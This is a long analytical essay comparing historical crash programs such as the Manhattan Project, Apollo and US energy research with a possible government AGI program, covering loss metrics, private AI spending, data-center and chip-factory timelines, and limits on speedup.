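The energy program was well funded. Between 1975 and 1980 the US government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology, in 2008 dollars, which matched Apollo's average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. As a share of the economy, its peak spending was about a quarter of either project's peak.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research by their funding, the threat behind them, the clarity of their goals and the customer for the technology. The biggest differences were in the last two. The Manhattan Project had to make a bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. Energy researchers had to provide a variety of fuels and technologies, make them commercially viable and protect the environment. These aims could conflict, since a cheap domestic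 fuel such as coal can also be dirty.

The government was also the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, so nobody had to sell them at a profit. But private companies and households buy energy, and government funding for developing a new source gave them no reason to pay extra for it.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a clear target and a workable route, but it lacked customers willing to pay the price of synthetic fuel. Congress created it after the second oil crisis to support large projects that companies thought too risky, such as plants to make liquid fuel from coal. The Energy Security Act of 1980 called for the capacity to make the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. The route was fairly well known because German factories had made fuel from coal on a large scale during the Second World War. Yet the program ended in 1986. Oil had become much cheaper, the Reagan administration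 did not support the corporation, and it had environmental and administrative problems.

AI is in a better position. Companies already sell it to a great many customers, and a government that wanted AGI for military or scientific purposes could buy it directly, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The lesson about multiple goals is more relevant, especially to a program with as many aims as the one Chessen and Martell proposed.

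### The German bomb program that never began

Germany had many excellent physicists and started investigating uranium in 1939, before the United States was making much effort. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany had no bomb program, although people have often asked why it failed. The uranium project was a small research effort on the possible uses of nuclear power. It cost about 10 million marks, while Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket.

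Popp and colleagues used the Manhattan Project's costs and staffing to work out what Germany could have done. A uranium bomb was out of reach, since the plants at Oak Ridge alone cost as much as about three V-2 programs. A plutonium bomb was more feasible, and German scientists knew from an American paper published in June 1940 that a reactor would produce a new element that might fuel one. If Germany had started an aggressive program around then and avoided major delays, it might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, though Popp and colleagues think this very unlikely.

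Above all, Germany lacked a clear idea of the target. Frisch and Peierls had apparently needed only a few days to write their 1940 memorandum in Britain, but nobody in Germany produced anything similar. An army report from February 1942 praised the new element in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters contained no research on the element or on the physics of an explosion. Officials therefore had no basis for approving an enormous program, which was the main reason for the lack of money.

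Historians disagree about how hard the scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they made as much progress as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by project members, who evidently had time for other research. That is good evidence that bomb work was not urgent, but it doesn't show whether the scientists were unwilling to build a bomb or had no orders to.

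Either way, the German case is a poor example of a crash program without a target, because Germany had no crash program. It does show that someone can sometimes supply a target with little effort. A memorandum of a few pages, which engineering could not have replaced, helped set off the British and American programs.

### A route that companies can measure

AI companies in late 2026 have a much better idea of what to do next than DARPA did in 1983. They train models with more computing power and better methods, and the models improve. The record score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, rose from 147 in April 2025 to almost 159 in March 2026. Seven models held the record in turn, each beating the last by less than three points. Small, steady gains like these are to be expected when engineers are improving a method that already works.

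Companies also track pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one in two would reduce the loss to 0.69.

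In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that loss is therefore the best guide to progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that on a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

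For METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. (Cotra is the forecaster who used the crash programs to cap spending.) Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the recent pace, OpenAI would need five to six months to get from 0.76 to its target range, compared with about three to four years at the earlier pace.

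The early line averages over uneven progress. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, as much as the line falls in more than three and a half years, so loss improved very little over the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering.

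One explanation for the sudden fall is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong commenter gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast pace may last only until it runs out of backlogged ideas and spare computing power.

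This explanation fits the long plateau well. It also suggests that a crash program with a bigger budget might have changed little, since OpenAI was one of the best-funded companies in the world during those two years and money alone evidently did not solve its problem.

The measurements may also be less reliable than they look. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, the philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small. After GPT-4, it also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the figure without any change in ability. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the fall.

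Even on the catch-up account, a company that solved its technical problems could still reach a lower loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as rare evidence from inside a leading lab that pre-training still brings gains. That answers one of the main worries of 2020, which was whether scaling up would keep working. It also weakens Martin and Halina's objection that nobody understands the principles of intelligence, because engineers have made large, repeatable gains without that understanding.

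### How far there is to go

Measuring progress in loss doesn't tell researchers how far away AGI is. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI can estimate when it will reach a loss of 0.70, but no theory connects that or any other level of loss to AGI. AI researchers have no agreed estimate for AGI even as rough as the Manhattan Project's early figure for its fuel. In terms of Levin and Maas's list, the field knows how resources relate to loss, but not how they relate to AGI.

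Loss also does not measure a large part of what makes models useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would lead them to do more reinforcement learning.

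Kaplan argued against using loss as a legal or voluntary limit, but the same weaknesses would apply if a government used it as a target. If officials paid companies to reach a loss of 0.68, the companies would have an incentive to lower the number in whatever way was easiest.

There are already signs that loss and capability can diverge. METR's researchers found that loss had broken from its earlier trend while two indexes of capability had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A new model might predict text far better than its predecessor but gain less from long reasoning, so its test scores would stay on trend. If this hypothesis is right, a sevenfold acceleration in loss may bring no comparable acceleration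 toward AGI.

Higher scores on tests of ability may not mean that models have improved at every kind of task. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, around the time companies began training models to reason. The exception was an index based on unusual programming problems, which allow models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these, which may be why progress there stayed steady. If so, some of the gains elsewhere reflect practice on particular kinds of task, and a program would have to keep adding new kinds until it had covered nearly everything people do.

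### Recognizing success

Martin and Halina's objection about recognizing AGI has held up best. After the Trinity test, everyone at the site knew the bomb worked. Recent AI models have produced no such agreement. In September, Brockman said that AGI was here with Astra, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Jagged" means the model is superb at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder.

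Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how large those gaps can be. Its staff gave models the kinds of jobs they regularly do themselves, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of each other. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in October that the two best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. They suggest that ordinary benchmarks overstate how much real work AI can do because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train their models for the test.

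A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, which are serious weaknesses in a system meant to do a researcher's job.

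These results may not hold for long. The previous version of Fable averaged 65 percent in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic gained 17 points with a single new version. Epoch is also one small organization with high standards, and a model could fail its tests while doing most office work well. The results are better evidence that people haven't agreed on what would count as reaching AGI than that AGI is far away.

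A government could avoid this problem by choosing a narrower goal. The Congressional Research Service lists five goals for Apollo, including preeminence in space and the ability to work on the Moon, which are nearly as vague as AGI. Kennedy narrowed them to a Moon landing, which anyone could watch on television. An AI program could aim for a system that meets Epoch's employee standard on every task, or for AIR-10, the tenfold research accelerator that Laye wanted.

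A goal like that would pass the recognition test. Possibility is also less in doubt than it was for the bomb in 1940, because human brains show that a physical object can have general intelligence, and recent models have matched or beaten people at a great deal of difficult work. The route is the least clear part. Companies know how to make the next model better, which is far more than DARPA knew in 1983, but nobody can list the problems that remain between current models and AGI. A crash program could plausibly bring the next few generations of models forward. Whether it would bring AGI forward by the same amount depends on whether those generations are all that is left or AGI still needs an idea that nobody has had.

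## Whether private money is scarce

The US government was able to speed up the atomic bomb and the Moon landing partly because nobody else would pay for them. Companies already spend a larger share of the economy on AI than the government spent on either program, so extra public money would speed up AGI less than it sped up those projects. However, a government could also supply some things that companies find hard to buy.

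### Who else would have paid

Private money was scarcest for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, since the government was the customer for both. No company had a reason to build Oak Ridge, and none stood to earn much by paying for a Moon landing.

Radar is a less clear case. Bell Telephone Laboratories had the engineers to develop its own gun-aiming radar, but there were almost no buyers for it outside the armed forces. Covid-19 vaccines had plenty of customers, and the large drug companies had capital, but they would not risk enough of it on early production because they could charge only a small fraction of what an early dose was worth to society.

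The vaccine case shows that money can be scarce for a particular step even in a rich industry. AI companies may likewise neglect work that mostly benefits other people, such as protecting their models from foreign spies or exploring an unfashionable approach to AGI that rivals could copy.

### The old programs as a share of GDP

The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak share of GDP at 0.4 percent, the same as it gives for the Manhattan Project, while Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent, which covers all of NASA.

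That explains only part of the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal year 1966, including $3.0 billion for Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4 percent of GDP, NASA's whole budget was about 0.6 percent. Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent would require a budget of about $6 billion, so they must have used a different measure of NASA's spending.

The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which is probably a mistake. It reports that the project took 1.0 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. Both figures can be right only if the government was spending about 40 percent of GDP, or between 33 and 47 percent allowing for rounding. Federal spending was that high at the height of the war and fell steeply afterwards, so the figures more likely describe fiscal 1944 or 1945. Those years also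 fit the project's history, since most of the money went into construction and employment peaked in June 1944.

### What companies are spending

Five companies expected to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment (capital expenditures). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, took the figures from the companies' announcements: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

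Most of this money has already been spent. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the first four companies spent over $515 billion in the first three quarters of the year. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which is 84 percent of their total for 2024.

To compare this with the old programs, we need an estimate of American GDP in 2026. Berg and Ho's figures imply that it was about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. It was growing at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in early 2026, before adjusting for inflation, according to *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, a government statistical release. That suggests about $32 trillion for 2026.

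| Spending | Share of US GDP | Equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| Apollo alone, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.6–0.8% | $190–256 billion |
| Five companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.6% | $828 billion |
| The part of it in the United States, at 70 percent | 1.8% | $580 billion |

The 70 percent is Epoch AI's rough figure for the big cloud companies. Even the smaller total is too high as a measure of AI spending, because it includes things like Amazon's warehouses. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, warns that capital spending includes such non-AI investment, but also notes that technology companies increasingly lease data centers, which would make the totals too low.

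*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, 2026) gives a better estimate. Juniewicz extended the 2015 to 2022 trend in national statistics on computer equipment, attributed spending above that trend to AI, and then added data center construction and networking equipment. The result was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion a year. This method could count some ordinary office computers as AI, or miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other computers.

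By this stricter measure, private AI investment in the United States was already twice the Manhattan Project's peak share and about equal to Berg and Ho's figure for NASA. It has probably risen since. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, so their spending grew nearly 60 percent by the third quarter. If AI investment grew at the same pace, it reached about 1.2 percent of GDP.

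Much of the equipment is imported. Soto and colleagues adjust for this when they estimate how much AI adds to American economic growth, but it matters less here because a company that buys an imported chip has still found the money for it. A more serious objection is that companies buy many of these chips to serve customers, whereas the Manhattan Project spent nearly everything on making a bomb. Spending on developing more capable models could be well below 1 percent of GDP.

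### One company's commitments

Anthropic shows how much a single AI developer can raise and promise to spend. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing to sell shares to the public disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This total, though larger, isn't comparable to the five companies' capital spending for the year. A later version of the filing put the commitments at $900.9 billion, with payments running until 2045. About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

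The commitments also overlap with the cloud companies' capital spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that at least $276.2 billion will go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies build data centers with their own money and charge Anthropic for using them, so adding the commitments to the capital spending would count some of the same computers twice.

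The $70.7 billion due from Anthropic alone in the next year is about 0.2 percent of GDP, or half the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. It slightly exceeds the company's revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay for now, but it is relying on continued growth.

### How much time more money would buy

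A government program the size of NASA at its peak would cost about $256 billion a year. That is a little more than Amazon alone expects to spend in 2026, and it would raise the five companies' total by 31 percent.

To convert that increase into time, let G be the government's yearly budget, S the companies' yearly spending and r the yearly growth of that spending. The program would bring forward a given level of total spending by:

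months saved = 12 × ln(1 + G ÷ S) ÷ ln(1 + r)

In the third quarter, the four largest spenders laid out 84 percent more than a year earlier. Several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would be growth of only about 21 percent on the five companies' 2026 total. The two rates give very different results:

| Government budget | If private spending grows 84% a year | If it grows 21% a year |
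|---|---|---|
| $128 billion (Manhattan Project's share) | 3 months | 9 months |
| $256 billion (NASA's share, by Berg and Ho's figure) | 5 months | 17 months |

So public money adds little while private spending is nearly doubling every year, because companies would soon spend as much anyway. It adds more if private spending slows. These figures are probably too high, since they assume that companies would not spend less in response and that the government's purchases would not raise prices. They also measure only when the money arrives. Berg and Ho get a larger saving when they convert budgets into compute because they also pool the companies' chips.

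AI companies already face high prices and late deliveries. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts at much higher prices than under its long-term ones. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Soto and colleagues report that high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need a lot of, is also becoming a constraint. When suppliers cannot deliver what companies have already ordered, another buyer with a large budget may just push up prices.

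A government could get more for its money by supporting a developer with good ideas but little capital, as the United States did with Moderna. The money would also go further on work that companies neglect. Matching a technology giant's chip purchases seems the least useful way to spend it.

### If investors retreat

Private money may not stay plentiful. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that all of the five companies in the $828 billion total except Microsoft spent more on capital investment that quarter than their operations brought in. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending and partly because Intel gave a poor forecast.

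One bad day on the stock market is weak evidence of a retreat, and the five companies barely changed their spending plans. But they are borrowing more, and lenders can change their minds quickly. If the companies halved their spending, a program funded at NASA's peak share of GDP would replace about three-fifths of the lost spending.

The government might keep construction going at a lower cost by promising to buy computing at a set price if private customers disappeared. If it guaranteed $100 billion of purchases and had a one-in-five chance of having to pay, the expected cost would be $20 billion, and it would pay nothing if private demand held up. Companies already make similar promises to each other. Anthropic, for example, owes its three cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Those promises are only as reliable as Anthropic's finances, while the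 government can borrow far more cheaply and for longer.

Whether a guarantee would bring AGI sooner depends on why the investors left. If they left because interest rates rose while models were still improving, a guarantee could prevent a delay of a year or more. If they left because bigger models had stopped getting better, the government would be paying for data centers when the field needed a new idea. A guarantee would also encourage companies to overbuild, because taxpayers would bear part of any losses.

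### What a government has besides money

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders first, which would help if suppliers were short of equipment. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also suggest that the government could use it to requisition electricity from existing power plants for a large data center.

Most of the customers waiting for AI equipment are also AI companies, so moving one project to the front of the line delays the others. Priority speeds up AGI only if the favored project makes better use of the chips. By contrast, when the Manhattan Project took steel and machine tools, it mostly delayed work unrelated to the bomb. American priority orders also have limited reach abroad. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the most common type of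 computer memory, and dominate production of the high-bandwidth kind.

Faster permits could help everyone at once. A federal agency can shorten its own reviews at little cost, as the FDA did for vaccines, which is something companies cannot buy. But state and local officials also regulate data centers and power lines, so a federal program would not eliminate every delay.

Governments also have security, which companies find expensive to provide. It would not directly bring AGI sooner, but it could stop a rival country from stealing a finished model and catching up immediately. The rules that keep spies out also make it harder for researchers to share results, so they might slow the project.

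Merging the companies' computing is probably the most powerful option. No company can do it alone, and it requires no new chips. Berg and Ho expect it to save a year in scaling up training, but research might not speed up by as much.

### Would one project be faster?

Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it unclear whether merging Western AGI projects into one would speed up the United States. Pooling computing power would make development faster, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. China might also respond by trying to obstruct American work, for example by blockading Taiwan.

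Forethought does not estimate the size of these effects, but a calculation shows how much slowdown from bureaucracy would cancel the benefit of pooling. Suppose that separate companies would reach AGI in five years and that pooling would reduce this to four. If bureaucracy slowed the merged project to 80 percent of its expected pace, it would take five years after all. If AGI were only two years away and pooling still saved one of them, the project would have to slow to half its expected pace to lose the whole gain. But it would have less time to get started, and six months spent negotiating with companies and moving staff would use up half of the year saved.

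The effect on a race with China is also uncertain. China might merge its own projects in response, leaving the American lead no larger. If the lead did grow, the United States would have room to slow down later and spend more time on safety, so speeding up now might reduce racing overall. But Forethought thinks a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

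A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help with security. It would also be a more attractive target, and thieves might attack it earlier and more seriously. The government could get some of the security benefit without a merger by protecting several companies or setting strict standards for them.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one project. Someone could accept this and still expect a merged project to be faster. But the argument weakens the case for a crash program, since pooling computing power is the main thing a government could add while private money is plentiful.

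### How often the government takes control

Governments have depended on many technologies without running their development. Private companies supplied much of the electricity, steel and explosives that armies needed, and civilian customers helped pay for them. Governments can leave the early stages of production open and keep only the last steps secret. For example, a country that knows all about jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without the designs.

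AGI might develop in the same way if models are a general input, like electricity, that armed forces adapt to their own secret purposes. It would be more like the bomb if a finished model were a weapon that anyone who stole it could use at once. The argument from electricity therefore depends on how much work it takes to adapt a trained model for military use. AGI also resembles the bomb in that training a frontier model takes a huge, visible cluster of chips, which governments could seize or guard, much as they could the enrichment plants.

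A count of past innovations gives a rough idea of how often the US government has been in charge. It uses a list of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023 collected by Bill Anderson-Samways, who also helped run the workshop on AIR-10. The list covers general-purpose technologies, ambitious scientific goals and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The government counts as having control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. By that definition it controlled 7.7 of the 27.5, or 28 percent. (The fractions come from cases of shared control.)

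| Group | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All innovations | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 5.4 of 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 2.3 of 12 | 19% |
| Cost the equivalent of over $1 billion today | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Cost less | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

The differences between the groups may mean little, because reclassifying one of the eight expensive innovations would change their share to 25 or 50 percent. Critics have also objected to how the count classifies some cases. It treats the airplane as private because the Wright brothers were, although aircraft makers worked largely for the government during the Second World War. It also treats the decoding of the human genome as private, although the government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. Some entries are as broad as nanotechnology, while others are single laboratory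 results. The defense is that the labels are only approximate and that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will be decisive.

Even a perfect count would measure who was in control, not how much time the government saved. The count is more relevant to how likely a government project is, and its result is close to the workshop participants' average estimate of 34 percent. The two estimates are not independent, because Anderson-Samways worked on the evidence behind both.

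For AGI, the 38 percent for expensive innovations is probably too high a starting point. Governments often ran such projects because nobody else could afford them, and that reason mostly no longer applies to AI. Tension with China is a reason to raise the estimate, since the government took control more often in wartime and during the Cold War. If the government does take over AGI development, it will probably do so to control the technology or keep it from a rival, and the companies will already have paid for most of the chips.

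## How much of AI development is physical engineering

About two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money went into construction, which a government can speed up by supplying labor, materials and legal priority. AI companies are also building on a huge scale. But a new model also requires experiments and training, and a bigger construction budget does little to speed up some of those steps.

### From chip factory to finished model

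| Part of the work | What it involves | Time it takes | What money and legal priority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Building factories and making AI chips | About three years for a new factory | Move existing chips quickly, but add factories slowly |
| Power and buildings | Data centers and their electricity | 4 to 16 months for a large data center, about 5 years for a very large power plant | Shorten the work a lot, especially by using existing power plants |
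| Experiments | Testing methods and data on smaller models | Hours to months each | Run more at once, though some have to wait for earlier results |
| Training runs | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning | About 100 days in Berg and Ho's calculation | Shorten a run somewhat, at a rising price |
| Ideas | Finding methods worth testing | Unpredictable | Pay more people to look |

Companies build their next data center while their researchers are still experimenting in the last one. Building it faster therefore speeds up the next model only if the researchers would be ready to train it sooner.

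### Months for a data center, years for a factory

xAI's Colossus, a private project, is the fastest-built large data center on record. It took just over 4 months, compared with 16 for other very fast projects, a compression factor of almost 4. Part of the saving came from choosing an easier job, as NASA did with lunar orbit rendezvous. xAI put the chips in an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines, so it didn't need a new building or have to wait for a full grid connection. A government could help other companies do the same, but time that companies already save on their own wouldn't count as the government's contribution.

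Berg and Ho thought that power would be harder to speed up than the rest of a cluster, since plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. They also cited an encouraging exception in Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built three gas plants with a total capacity of 14.4 gigawatts in 27.5 months. That is a compression factor of 2.2 relative to the usual five years. Repeating it in the United States would require large gas turbines, and by 2025 their makers were quoting waits of several years. A priority order could move an AI project up that queue, but other power companies would then wait longer.

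Taking electricity from existing plants would be quicker. Berg and Ho considered two sites where developers were already planning large data centers, Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. They estimated that raising either site to the 7.4 gigawatts their project needs would take about 2.6 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. The government would eventually have to find replacement power, but the data center could operate before that power was available.

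Chip factories are the hardest of the three to speed up. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in the spring of 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. Builders there worked around the clock with large government subsidies, but the factory makes older, less demanding chips, so the comparison probably overstates how much time the extra effort saved. Advanced factories also need lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply.

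At those speeds, a factory that the government started today would produce its first chips between mid-2029 and mid-2030. If AGI arrives before then, the factory will have contributed nothing. A crash program that aimed to finish sooner would have to rely on chips from existing factories, and AI companies have already ordered most of those chips.

### Trial runs and the length of a run

The trial runs that worried Berg and Ho are necessary because methods that work on a small model can fail on a large one. The training run they project, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would be 500 times the size of Grok 3's, so engineers would have a lot to test at intermediate scales.

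The delay depends on how much engineers are willing to increase the size of each run. Suppose each run takes 100 days and engineers need 60 days to study the results before starting the next. If they increase the size at most tenfold at a time, they need two trial runs before the final one, and the sequence takes 420 days, or about 14 months. If they increase it at most threefold at a time, they need five trial runs, and the sequence takes about 30 months, which is as long as the period between Berg and Ho's article and the end of 2027.

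More chips would shorten the trials. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need only about two days of computing on the finished cluster. Engineers would still need time to understand what went wrong, and the project would have to either wait until construction ended to begin its trials or start earlier on a fraction of the chips.

Even a single run is partly sequential. Software adjusts the model after each batch of examples, and the next batch has to start from the adjusted model. Engineers can use more chips to process bigger batches, which reduces the number of steps, but the returns diminish. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues found that the trade-off roughly follows this equation:

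(N ÷ N min − 1) × (E ÷ E min − 1) = 1

N is the number of steps and E is the number of examples the model processes, and N min and E min are the smallest values that could work. A run with twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples. A second run with only 1.25 times the minimum number of steps needs five times the minimum number of examples. If every step takes equally long, the second run finishes in five-eighths of the time of the first but uses two and a half times as much computing. This is a version of Scherer's time-cost curve based on measurements, although they come from models far smaller than today's.

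### Why late staff can slow a project

Money can also pay for more researchers and engineers, but software projects absorb new people badly. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New staff have to learn the project from the people already doing the work. Someone has to divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with, since doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

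Suppose ten engineers have three months of work left, or 30 person-months, and a manager adds ten more engineers. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team completes only 10 person-months of work. Then all twenty work at full speed and finish the remaining 20 person-months in one month. The job still takes three months. With four months of work left, the new staff would have saved half a month, and with two months left, they would have delayed the project by half a month.

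Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification, and staff who arrive early enough do help. The law matters most for a government that merges rival companies when AGI already seems close, because hundreds of good researchers would have to learn unfamiliar code. Construction suffers less from this problem. Many Manhattan Project workers soon quit, but a new electrician could be useful within days.

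### The limit on the speedup

Some of the schedule responds to mobilization and some doesn't. Let f be the share of the schedule that mobilization can speed up, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The speedup of the whole project is:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

This is Amdahl's law again, but f now includes work that any kind of government help could speed up, whereas surface area included only work that people can divide among themselves. Setting k to 4 is generous because it assumes a government could speed up all of that work about as much as xAI sped up the building of Colossus.

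| Share that mobilization can speed up (f) | Speedup with k = 4 | A five-year schedule becomes | Speedup if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 years | 5 |
| 0.3 | about 1.3 | 3.9 years | about 1.4 |

With f at 0.8, a crash program saves three years. With f at 0.3, it saves a little over a year, and an unlimited budget would save only a year and a half.

Nobody has measured f for AI. The share of spending that goes into data centers is no substitute, because the most expensive steps often don't determine when a project finishes. Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, yet its implosion design was on the critical path until a few months before the test. To estimate f for AI, researchers would need to know how long the developers of each recent model spent waiting for chips, experimental results, training runs and new ideas. Companies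 don't publish this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI systems and how the company allocates its computing. Those figures would help, but they would not show which steps were delaying the others.

### What has driven recent progress

There is no direct measurement of f, so the best evidence comes from what has made models better. A government could speed up progress by assembling more chips if the gains came mostly from bigger training runs, but it would have to speed up research if they came mostly from better methods.

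Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. Berg and Ho estimate that Grok 3 had used about four times as many in early 2025, and their projected run for 2027 would use at least 2,000 times as many.

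The size of the largest training run is an unreliable measure of progress toward AGI. Anthropic far surpassed Grok 3 with a fraction of its training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, and that progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

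But "most" leaves room for exceptions. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If those are the exceptions, size still matters a good deal for the company's best models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, as Epoch projects, the two together improve 24-fold a year. By this rough conversion, a training run two years ahead of the compute trend, with 16 times the expected compute, gains about ten months of combined progress (12 × ln 16 ÷ ln 24). A run 1.2 years ahead gains about six months. Pooling chips for one giant run would therefore bring a given level of capability forward by less than half the time that the compute figures suggest.

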